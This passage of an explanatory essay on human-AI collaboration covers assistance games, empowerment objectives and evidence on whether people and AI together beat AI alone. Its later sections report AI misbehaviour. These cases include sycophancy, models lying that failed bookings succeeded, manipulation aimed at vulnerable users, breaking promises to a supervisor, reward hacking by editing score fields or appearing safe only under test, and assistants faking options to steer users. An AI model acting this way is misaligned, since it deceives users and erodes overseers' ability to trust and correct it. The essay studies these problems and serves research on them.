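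In the second, more troubling case, an assistant needs to know whether a user prefers computers built around graphics processors, but the only two machines available have ordinary processors. The assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine and watches which one she picks. This resembles the diabetes chatbot's pretended dislike of rain, except that here the user makes a real choice based on false information. Emmons and colleagues call the behaviour "interference" rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate probabilities. But few users know their assistant's strategy, and the fake choice deceives the rest in the ordinary sense.

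The third reason is human error. Someone must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better setting, and a long manual also gives its value. In the model, she makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If she learns from the manual that the better setting is worth only 1, she picks the wrong one 27% of the time. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average and picks the wrong one less than 2% of the time. She gets an average of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

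In the first two cases, the assistant doesn't need to hide anything if it can talk with the person, which supports designing AI as a collaborator that people can talk to. Emmons and colleagues caution that talking takes time and that people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other. Talking doesn't help in the third case, where the assistant has no private information to share and is managing the person's weaknesses for her own good.

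### Building houses with a hidden blueprint

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were fewer than about 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain one point for each correct change to the building and lose one point for each incorrect change.

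A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed to train an assistant to help a person build. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. It did slightly more when Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded it only for the blocks it placed itself, but they warn that an assistant with a reward separate from the person's might prevent the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

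AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The program then simulates many possible sequences of actions and chooses one that scores well under those predictions. It trains with a simulated person, which Laidlaw and colleagues built by recording five people over 18 building sessions and combining a model that imitates them with planning.

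Working with the resulting simulated builder, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Human participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when someone removed a block from a wall that was too high, it removed the others in the same row.

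The experiment shows that developers can train a useful assistant this way in a fairly complicated setting. It is less informative about alignment. It did not include an off switch, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained on human ratings, because that method is hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. The training program also had the blueprint and could calculate the reward exactly, whereas nobody has an exact specification of a good newspaper article or a good life.

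Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still lose reward if the judge noticed. For programming, developers could use tests that the simulated user can't see, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the user had missed. Both ideas are sensible, but the judge and the tests may also miss problems.

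The theorems describe a player that maximises the shared reward, but training a network in the game produces one that scored well during practice. It may have learned a proxy, such as making houses look like the ones it practised on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left out this problem, called inner alignment, when they wrote in 2016 that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the robot's lack of information. They reasoned that designers who could describe the right reward could simply program it in.

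### Do today's assistants treat instructions as evidence?

Developers generally train commercial assistants on ratings and tests, not in games with hidden goals. An assistant trained this way might still behave like a good player of such a game, but two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that current models don't do so reliably.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most timed-out payments went through, so the module would charge customers twice. An agent that treated the instruction as evidence of what the owner wanted would check the records before adding the module.

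Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks like this one. Each had five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's files or by running experiments, but the first instruction covered at most two of them. Eight frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with these partial instructions than with full ones. Their success rates remained lower even when a simulated user told them what had gone wrong after each of up to four attempts. The models scored 16 to 34 points higher when prompted to treat instructions as evidence than when prompted to follow them literally.

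The tasks are deliberately awkward, so ordinary users should expect smaller losses. But incomplete instructions are common. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. It is less clear whether the agents failed because of their goals or their ability. Many repaired the reported fault without finding the rule behind it, or never opened the decisive record, which a well-meaning but careless programmer might also do.

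Thinking for longer does not seem to help. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer clarifying questions when set to reason more. The models appeared to use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to their first interpretation of the question.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' alternative, REVOIR, makes a calculation much like the one in the off-switch game. A language model lists what the user might mean, predicts her answer to a question under each possibility, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's time. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples from other users.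 A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

The users were simulated, but REVOIR suggests that developers can add some of the behaviour of an assistance game to an existing model without retraining it. They cannot add the game's guarantee, because the same language model estimates both what the user wants and how well its action would serve her. If training has distorted what the model treats as good help, both estimates will be distorted too.

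### Helping without guessing the goal

Some researchers avoid having to infer a person's hidden goal by training an assistant to increase her *empowerment*, meaning her influence over what happens next. They usually measure this by how much knowing her actions helps predict the future. If every door in a corridor is locked, she stays in the corridor whichever one she tries, so knowing her choice doesn't help predict where she will be. An assistant that unlocks the doors increases her empowerment without knowing where she wants to go.

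Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They reasoned that people have little influence while they write predictable text, so an assistant should write that text and then stop. Their method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is in programs people have already written. It selects the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to write that much. For example, the assistant might finish a routine function heading and leave the programmer to decide what the function does.

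In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made 38% fewer suggestions, which may partly explain why they preferred it.

Ellis and colleagues describe their method as a special case of an assistance game that uses empowerment in place of the person's unknown reward. It uses no ratings, so the training doesn't reward the assistant for flattery. But empowerment is still a proxy, and the method approximates it with another proxy, predictability. Text doesn't always become hard to predict where a decision matters. If most programmers store passwords in the same insecure way, the assistant will fill in the insecure code without pausing.

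Increasing one person's influence can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so her colleagues can't arrange their own meetings. They placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. Depending on the conditions, helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds. These percentages do not carry over to offices, because the worlds were deliberately cramped and the bystanders could not adapt. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The rate of harm depended heavily on the assistant's objective, so designers could try to reduce it by changing that objective.

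*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that accounts for several people, their limited rationality, and whether they can reach their goals. This objective requires a model of how people with given goals behave, which brings back much of the difficulty that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

### Who is collaborating with whom?

An assistance game has two players with identical rewards. Critics of the word "collaboration" argue that real arrangements between people and AI involve more than two parties, whose interests differ.

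In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue that collaborators need similar status, including comparable abilities to act intentionally and take responsibility. They say a machine may choose how to reach its goals, but people always set those goals, and those people may not be the ones who work with it. They see workplace AI as mainly an extension of capital rather than labour, because an employer will usually own a worker's AI "colleague".

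In the pharmaceutical laboratory, the company might set up the assistant so that the company's wishes define the reward. The scientist would then be a source of information about what the company wants, and perhaps have no say in its decisions about her job. All the theorems could hold even though the assistant would not be working for her. But Evans, Robbins and Bryson are too confident that people always choose a machine's ends, because a trained model may pursue a proxy that neither the company nor the scientist chose.

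Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, objects that the term hides the people whose work makes AI possible and gives the product credit that belongs to them. Ordinary software depends on its programmers, but AI also depends on people who label training examples, many of them in poor countries. Sarkar cites *Time* magazine's report that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling material used to build ChatGPT's filters for toxic content, and that the work left many with lasting mental health problems. These workers also matter to alignment because their judgements help determine what a model learns to treat as acceptable, yet an assistance game has no player to represent them.

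Sarkar would prefer to call AI a tool or an instrument. Those terms make responsibility clearer, but they suggest that the user directs every step. A research agent might write to a competitor without being told to, and a user who thinks of it as a tool may not check whether it has.

The assumption of identical rewards is also doubtful for commercial reasons. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) argues that researchers should not treat human-AI interaction as a collaborative game by default, because a producer can gain at a user's expense. For instance, a company can design a chatbot to encourage emotional dependence. The company has then set the reward in the game between the user and the chatbot.

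*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) gives the best defence of shared agency. It argues that a person and an AI system can together form a single agent if their goals are aligned, their abilities complement each other, and they interact in a stable and reliable way. The system doesn't need feelings or equal status. A doctor who understands a patient's circumstances and a system that finds patterns in thousands of scans might together qualify as one agent.

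An obvious objection is that a doctor's notebook might qualify too. The paper's answer is that some contributions are part of the joint thinking, while others are only tools for it. The boundary is vague, but so is the one between a colleague and a contractor, and people still use that distinction. This account explains better than Sarkar's why working with an agent that plans, answers and adapts differs from using a chisel.

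The concept of shared agency helps less with alignment, because aligned goals are its first condition. The paper calls for a deep integration of human values with the machine's objectives and explicitly leaves open how to achieve it. A hospital would therefore have to establish that its diagnostic system shares the doctor's goals before calling the two a joint agent.

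## Do people and AI together still do better than AI alone?

Even if a hospital could establish that its diagnostic system shared a doctor's goals, it would still want to know whether the doctor and the system together made better diagnoses than the system alone. Much of the hybrid intelligence programme's case for keeping people involved depends on the assumption that they would. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) go further in *AI-teaming*, a review of research on human-AI teams, and write that organisations would use such teams only if they outperformed people or AI working alone.

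### Helping a person and beating the machine

AI *augments* someone when she does better with it than without it. A person and an AI show *complementarity*, or synergy, when they do better together than either does alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, write these as two differences, where P is performance, H is the person and A is the AI:

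- Augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)
- Complementarity = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

The second can be negative when the first is positive. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Augmentation | Complementarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
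| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI made people much better at judging hotel reviews, but a travel website would classify more reviews correctly by using the AI's answers alone. In the bird task, people alone did better than the AI alone, and people working with the AI did better than either.

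### The average result

These examples fit the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found when they combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each gap in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than AI at the task, but fell short of AI alone by 0.54 when AI was better.

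Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad could easily make the result worse. We therefore know much less about other arrangements. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Pairs did better at creating things, such as texts or images, than at choosing between options, but even in creative tasks it was uncertain whether they outperformed the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

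Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that generative AI has not changed the result so far. They had AI agents search the literature and extract the results, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons included a test of AI alone, so researchers still usually can't tell whether the person was needed.

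Two findings in the update are more encouraging for the programme. Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers, although the 2024 review had found no such effect. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both as hypotheses, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work and included only peer-reviewed experiments, which usually test models that companies have since replaced.

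People working with an AI sometimes do better than the AI alone, even when the AI is better than they are. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o scored higher than both. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which got only 39% right alone, raised people's scores by an estimated 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't merely copying its answers.

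Being able to discuss a question with the AI seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment with 1,621 people, in which those given AI advice could read it but not discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. In the experiment with conversations, people who were better at inferring what the AI knew also worked better with it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. This supports the programme's interest in theory of mind, although the finding is about theory of mind in people, not in AI. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that people adapt to current models but the models don't yet adapt to people, which is the programme's goal for adaptive AI. Both models date from 2024, however, and people can add little to a model that answers nearly every question correctly.

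### Who should win a disagreement?

Whether a pair beats its stronger member depends mainly on what happens when the two disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves this for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a radiologist judges a scan, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision, always keeping her answer if the AI agrees. The pair beats the AI alone exactly when she rejects more of its wrong answers than its right ones, because each wrong answer she rejects gains a case and each right one loses a case. For the same reason, the pair beats the radiologist alone exactly when she switches from a wrong answer to a right one more often than the reverse.

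The first condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. If the AI misreads 20 scans in 100, she has 20 chances to correct it and 80 chances to wrongly overrule it, but if it misreads only one, those numbers become one and 99.

Campagner and colleagues examined seven sets of clinical data, five of which used a simulated AI. In three, the combination of clinicians and AI was more accurate than either alone, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was the most accurate and the clinicians alone were the least. In one of these four, 12 radiologists looked for knee lesions in MRI scans. They were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with help, while the AI was right 80% of the time. They overruled the AI correctly 202 times and incorrectly 238 times.

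Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians deferred to the AI too little, rather than falling into the "dominance trap" the paper describes, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. When the radiologists were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in only 21 of 223 cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer in 238 of 284. In all four data sets where clinician and AI together fell short, clinicians who started out wrong kept their answer more often than they accepted the AI's correct one. A hospital could fix this by telling clinicians to accept the AI's answer whenever they disagree with it, but then it wouldn't need them to look at the scans.

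Doctors can also contribute without settling disagreements themselves. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors and five AI models on over 2,100 written cases. When researchers combined these diagnoses into simulated groups, mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different mistakes. This is good evidence that doctors contributed knowledge that the models lacked, but weaker evidence for collaboration, because the researchers combined the diagnoses and nobody had to decide whether to believe a machine. The models were also of roughly the GPT-4 generation, and newer ones may leave fewer mistakes for doctors to correct.

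### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI's agreement can also mislead people. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating an AI's advice as independent of what one already knows when both draw partly on the same evidence.

In one of their examples, one person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor flags 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and an AI is equally accurate. After a single flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI rely on separate evidence, two flags raise the chance to 83%, which may justify treatment. But if the AI reads the same scan in the same way and flags exactly the same patients as the doctor, its flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the AI's flag for an independent second opinion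 will put the chance at 83% and may treat someone who is probably healthy.

In Amin and colleagues' general model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The table shows the average squared errors (lower is better) that their formulas give when the overlap is 45% and the person's clues are worth as much as the background knowledge she started with.

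| | Person alone | AI alone | Pair, if she double-counts | Pair, if she combines the evidence perfectly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI has as many clues as she has | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.420 |
| AI has twice as many | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.331 |

Even if she double-counts, she and an equally well-informed AI do better together than either does alone, but she should leave the decision to the better AI. Deferring becomes the better choice when the AI has about one and a half times as many clues as she has. The pair does worse as overlap rises. Above 50% overlap, a weak AI leaves her worse off than having no AI, and above 75%, with these numbers, the pair can't beat both members however strong the AI is.

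Amin and colleagues prove that someone who combined the evidence perfectly would always add value. In the second row, though, that value is the difference between 0.333 and 0.331, because the AI already has nine tenths of her clues.

They argue that AI alone will eventually do better than people and AI together if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Training and better interfaces could delay this. So could building AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. Such a system might score worse on its own but help a doctor more, so a developer would have reason to build it only if hospitals planned to keep the doctor. This is one way the programme's aim could change what engineers build.

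### What happened to the centaurs

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that came to outplay them. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and the next year introduced "advanced chess," in which players could consult a chess program during the game. These human-machine teams became known as centaurs. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), centaurs outperformed both the best people and the best machines in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The programs were already stronger than their human partners, so a weaker human partner can still improve a machine's results.

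Kasparov concluded that how people and machines worked together could matter more than how good either was. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes him as writing that "weak human plus machine plus better process" beat a strong computer alone, and even beat a strong player who had a machine but a worse process.

The human role changed as chess engines improved. At first people handled strategy and left tactics to the engine. Later, according to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), they increasingly did what Kasparov called "quality control", checking that the engine's moves fitted their broader plan. In a 2023 study discussed by Ciancarini and Pareschi, Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues compared conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. They found that once strong engines were involved, chess skill predicted the winner less well,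 and skill at choosing and tuning engines mattered more.

Today's best engines far exceed Deep Blue. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that someone working with a much stronger engine has fewer chances to improve its moves but can still make them worse. It is hard to say exactly when human help stopped being worthwhile, partly because researchers have seldom measured its value. Only seven of the 84 recent chess studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped evaluated whether people and AI did better together.

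*Modeling the Centaur* suggests that people and AI together could, in principle, still do better than AI alone. It describes simulated teams that pair Leela, a powerful chess engine, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. A team that always chose the better of the two programs' moves could outperform either program. But a network trained without chess expertise recognised the programs' relative advantages better than a chess expert did. If this holds more widely, AI could replace people in choosing between human and AI proposals as well as in making them.

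In chess, AI still helps people improve (augmentation), even if people can no longer improve an engine's play (complementarity). Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which four grandmasters studied ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, and played better afterwards. People have also kept their place in the sport because audiences want to watch them play and tournaments ban engines. Hospitals can't assume that patients will have a similar preference for human diagnosis.

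### A diagnosis and an algorithm

In October 2026, Microsoft published results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to physicians. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports the news site TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, whereas specialists or teams would handle the hardest cases in a real hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not show how patients would fare.

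The larger gap for hybrid intelligence is that Microsoft did not test physicians and AI together, so the study gives only two of the three numbers in the formulas above. If physicians using MAI-DxO got 60% of the hard cases right, they would have scored 24 points higher than physicians alone and 23 points lower than the AI alone. The earlier experiments suggest that such a wide difference in ability hurts the pair's chances, but nobody can calculate the pair's score from the other two numbers. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which could supply that score if some of the doctors work with the system and the researchers also score the system alone.

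People might still have work to do when AI has the ideas. Suppose an AI comes up with the main ideas for a faster way to find the shortest length of cable that would connect all the villages in a district. Three computer scientists then verify, simplify and clarify its proof that the method works.

Checking and simplifying the proof would be real work, because mathematicians can't rely on a proof until someone or something has checked it, and they can't easily build on one that nobody understands. But software can check proofs written in a formal language, and simplifying a correct proof doesn't make it more correct. An experiment that counted only right answers might therefore show that the three researchers added nothing. Licklider reserved both supplying ideas and evaluating results for people. Here the researchers would still evaluate the results, but the machine would supply the ideas.

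### What people can still add

People can most clearly improve on a stronger AI when they know something it doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that correctly predicts a man's weekly trips to the cinema, and someone who can correct it because they know he has just broken his leg. Similarly, a doctor might notice something at the bedside that never reaches the patient's record. This advantage lasts only while the AI lacks the information. If the doctor can type what she saw into the system, her observations are still needed, but she may not need to make the decision.

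People's values are a more durable contribution, because they help determine which answer is right. If one treatment offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one, better diagnosis won't settle which one a patient should choose. An AI might predict her choice, as value inference tries to do, but the prediction is right only if it matches her preference. Experiments on complementarity mostly leave out such choices because they need an objective way to score the result. However, this argument supports a role for the patient more than for the doctor, and for the client of an automated laboratory more than for the scientist.

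Choosing a research problem involves both predicting which results will lead somewhere and deciding which are worth having. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that automate research, King (2026) writes that human scientists are still better at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable, and have other strengths such as a better practical understanding of experiments. Yet King also describes a goal of automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 and reports that progress is ahead of schedule. AI may well learn to predict which results will lead somewhere. Software might eventually pick the most promising compound for the pharmaceutical scientist, but it could not settle by prediction alone whether a rare disease in children should come before a common one in old age.

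### If performance is the reason to keep people

A case for human involvement that rests on performance fails where people make performance worse. On current evidence, that case can be made for human-AI teams where people are still the stronger partner or have information the AI lacks, and perhaps where the two do different parts of the job. It is much weaker for having a person review a stronger AI's answers and make the final decision, at least if the aim is accuracy. Researchers would also have to repeat the tests for each new model, since a person who improves one model's results may worsen those of a newer one.

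Supporters of the programme could give other reasons. Kulveit and colleagues observe that researchers studying human-AI teams still value collaboration mainly for raising scores, and they want these researchers to value people's learning and control as well. Those reasons still hold when a better model comes out, but acting on them can lead to more errors. In the knee study, keeping the radiologists in charge led to about three extra errors per hundred scans, and patients could reasonably ask how they benefited.

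Keeping people involved may protect against a misaligned AI. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation can be the right measure when AI does not share human values, or when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A radiologist who slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary days might be worth keeping if she would stop a system that was working against its patients. But she would have to recognise when to overrule it, and in the knee study, more than half of the radiologists' decisions to overrule the AI were wrong.

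## Does a collaborator have less reason to deceive?

A radiologist can stop an AI system that works against her patients only if it has not misled her. One argument for designing AI as her partner is that a partner would gain less from misleading her than a system that reads scans alone. The partner would work for shorter stretches without her, so it would have fewer chances to hide anything. It would ask her what she wants instead of guessing and covering up wrong guesses. It would have no long-range goal of its own for her to obstruct, and it would have to explain its findings to her.

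Working closely with a person reduces deception only if it makes false beliefs harder to create or less useful to the system.

### Short stretches and frequent questions

The automated laboratory described earlier could run an experiment twenty times and report only the two runs that worked. A scientist who sees every result as it arrives would notice the other eighteen. Regular contact helps against this kind of deception, which depends on her absence, but it doesn't help against deception that happens through the contact itself, such as telling her that a weak idea is promising.

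Contact with a supervisor can even give a model an occasion to lie. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, tested models on a programming task with a supervisor. The model had to promise the supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could not complete the task without that tool. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, which had received no safety training, usually broke its promise. Without a supervisor, it would not have made the promise. But the promise also made the misconduct easy to prove, because anyone with the log could compare what the model promised with what it did next.

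Asking questions helps the assistant in an assistance game, because its reward depends on how things turn out for the person. An assistant trained on people's ratings can instead use the answers to find opinions to agree with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants, which praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and often abandoned correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure. A radiologist could avoid some of this by getting the system's reading before she gives her own, though this would make their work together less conversational.

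Questions from the person to the system look more useful. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting of about 25 researchers, where one group ranked some 30 ways of testing lie detectors, tools that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's answers or internal activity. One of the group's favourites was to ask the model follow-up questions about its motives and apply the detector to the answers. A system that people question all day would produce many answers to check. But the participants agreed almost unanimously that anyone testing a detector must first establish whether the model is actually lying, which a user in the middle of her work can seldom do. How well people spot deception without a detector is a separate problem.

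### How approval produces flattery

A model can become sycophantic without anyone asking for flattery. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has stopped speaking to her sister after they quarreled over a borrowed car, and asks whether she was right.

1. The assistant could give many replies. Some take her side, and others ask how her sister sees the quarrel.
2. She gives a thumbs-up to a reply that takes her side. It is warm and well written, and she has no neutral account to check it against.
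3. Developers use many such ratings to train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which replies people will like. It learns that people tend to like agreement.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the replies that this network scores highly more common, even for users who would have preferred criticism.

Sharma and colleagues found evidence for the second and third steps. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

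OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

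Before the release, the model had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The trial could not have provided much reassurance, because users will rate a model well if it has learned to please them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They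 also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

These results are awkward for the hybrid intelligence programme. Akata and colleagues called for machines that "challenge our thinking", but the programme's later model of a good team counts users' satisfaction as part of the team's effectiveness. The woman who quarrelled with her sister would probably report high satisfaction, and the model would count that in the team's favour.

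We may not learn much about more calculated lies from studying sycophancy. The group at the FAR.AI workshop rated collections of sycophantic replies poorly as tests for lie detectors, because it considered them too easy or too unlike realistic deception. But training on user feedback can also produce outright lies.

### Lying to the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant made bookings with a tool that sometimes failed. It learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users who believed this gave it better ratings.

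In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The assistant learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving properly with the others. A developer who read 50 conversations at random would expect to find one with such a user. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and having another model veto bad replies during training. These measures sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

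The models were small by today's standards, and real users might have complained when they arrived at a restaurant and found they had no reservation. The GPT-4o episode showed that ratings from real people can also corrupt a model, although that model flattered users indiscriminately rather than lying to particular ones.

Replacing users' ratings with automatic scores doesn't remove the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, put models in four test environments with loopholes in the scoring. The models learned shortcuts such as overclaiming that their answers were correct, appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests, and changing a score field they could access. In some cases, their normal performance score stayed the same or improved as a shortcut became more common. An autonomous system therefore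 also has reasons to cheat, though it may gain more from exploiting a scoring program than from pleasing a person.

### Modelling another mind

An assistant that lies only to certain users must be able to predict how they will react. The hybrid intelligence programme aims to give machines this ability, called theory of mind, for teamwork. Its agenda draws on research by Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij at Groningen.

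*First-order* theory of mind is a model of what someone else believes, wants or intends. *Second-order* theory of mind is a model of what someone else believes about another mind, often one's own, as in the earlier example of two people trying not to collide in a corridor.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference. Suppose both players have mostly chosen rock so far. A player with no theory of mind expects another rock and plays paper. A first-order player expects her opponent to predict rock from her and play paper, so she plays scissors. A second-order player expects her opponent to predict paper from her and play scissors, so she plays rock.

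In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated players competing in four games. Players with first-order or second-order theory of mind clearly did better than opponents with less, but a third order added little.

They later studied negotiation in *Negotiating with other minds* (2017), using the game Colored Trails. Two players trade coloured chips that let them move across a board. Neither knows the other's destination, and a trade can benefit both or favour one of them. First-order theory of mind was of limited use in this game, but second-order theory of mind helped a great deal. Any offer reveals information. If a player asks for red chips, for example, her partner may conclude that her route crosses red squares. A second-order player can anticipate this and choose offers that communicate what she needs. Human participants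 who negotiated with the programs also used second-order theory of mind when their partner was capable of it.

According to Akata and colleagues, such software can also help people achieve better results in negotiations.

However, a player who can make her needs clear can also disguise them. She could ask for blue chips she doesn't need, then appear generous by dropping the demand. This gains her nothing if both players want exactly the same outcome, but it may gain her a lot if their interests differ. Theory of mind makes a system better at influencing what others believe, and its reward determines whether it benefits more from giving them accurate beliefs or false ones. Teams of people and AI may resemble Colored Trails more than pure cooperation. The pharmaceutical scientist needs to know whether her compound works, but the assistant's training may have rewarded it for pleasing her.

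### Does a collaborator have goals of its own?

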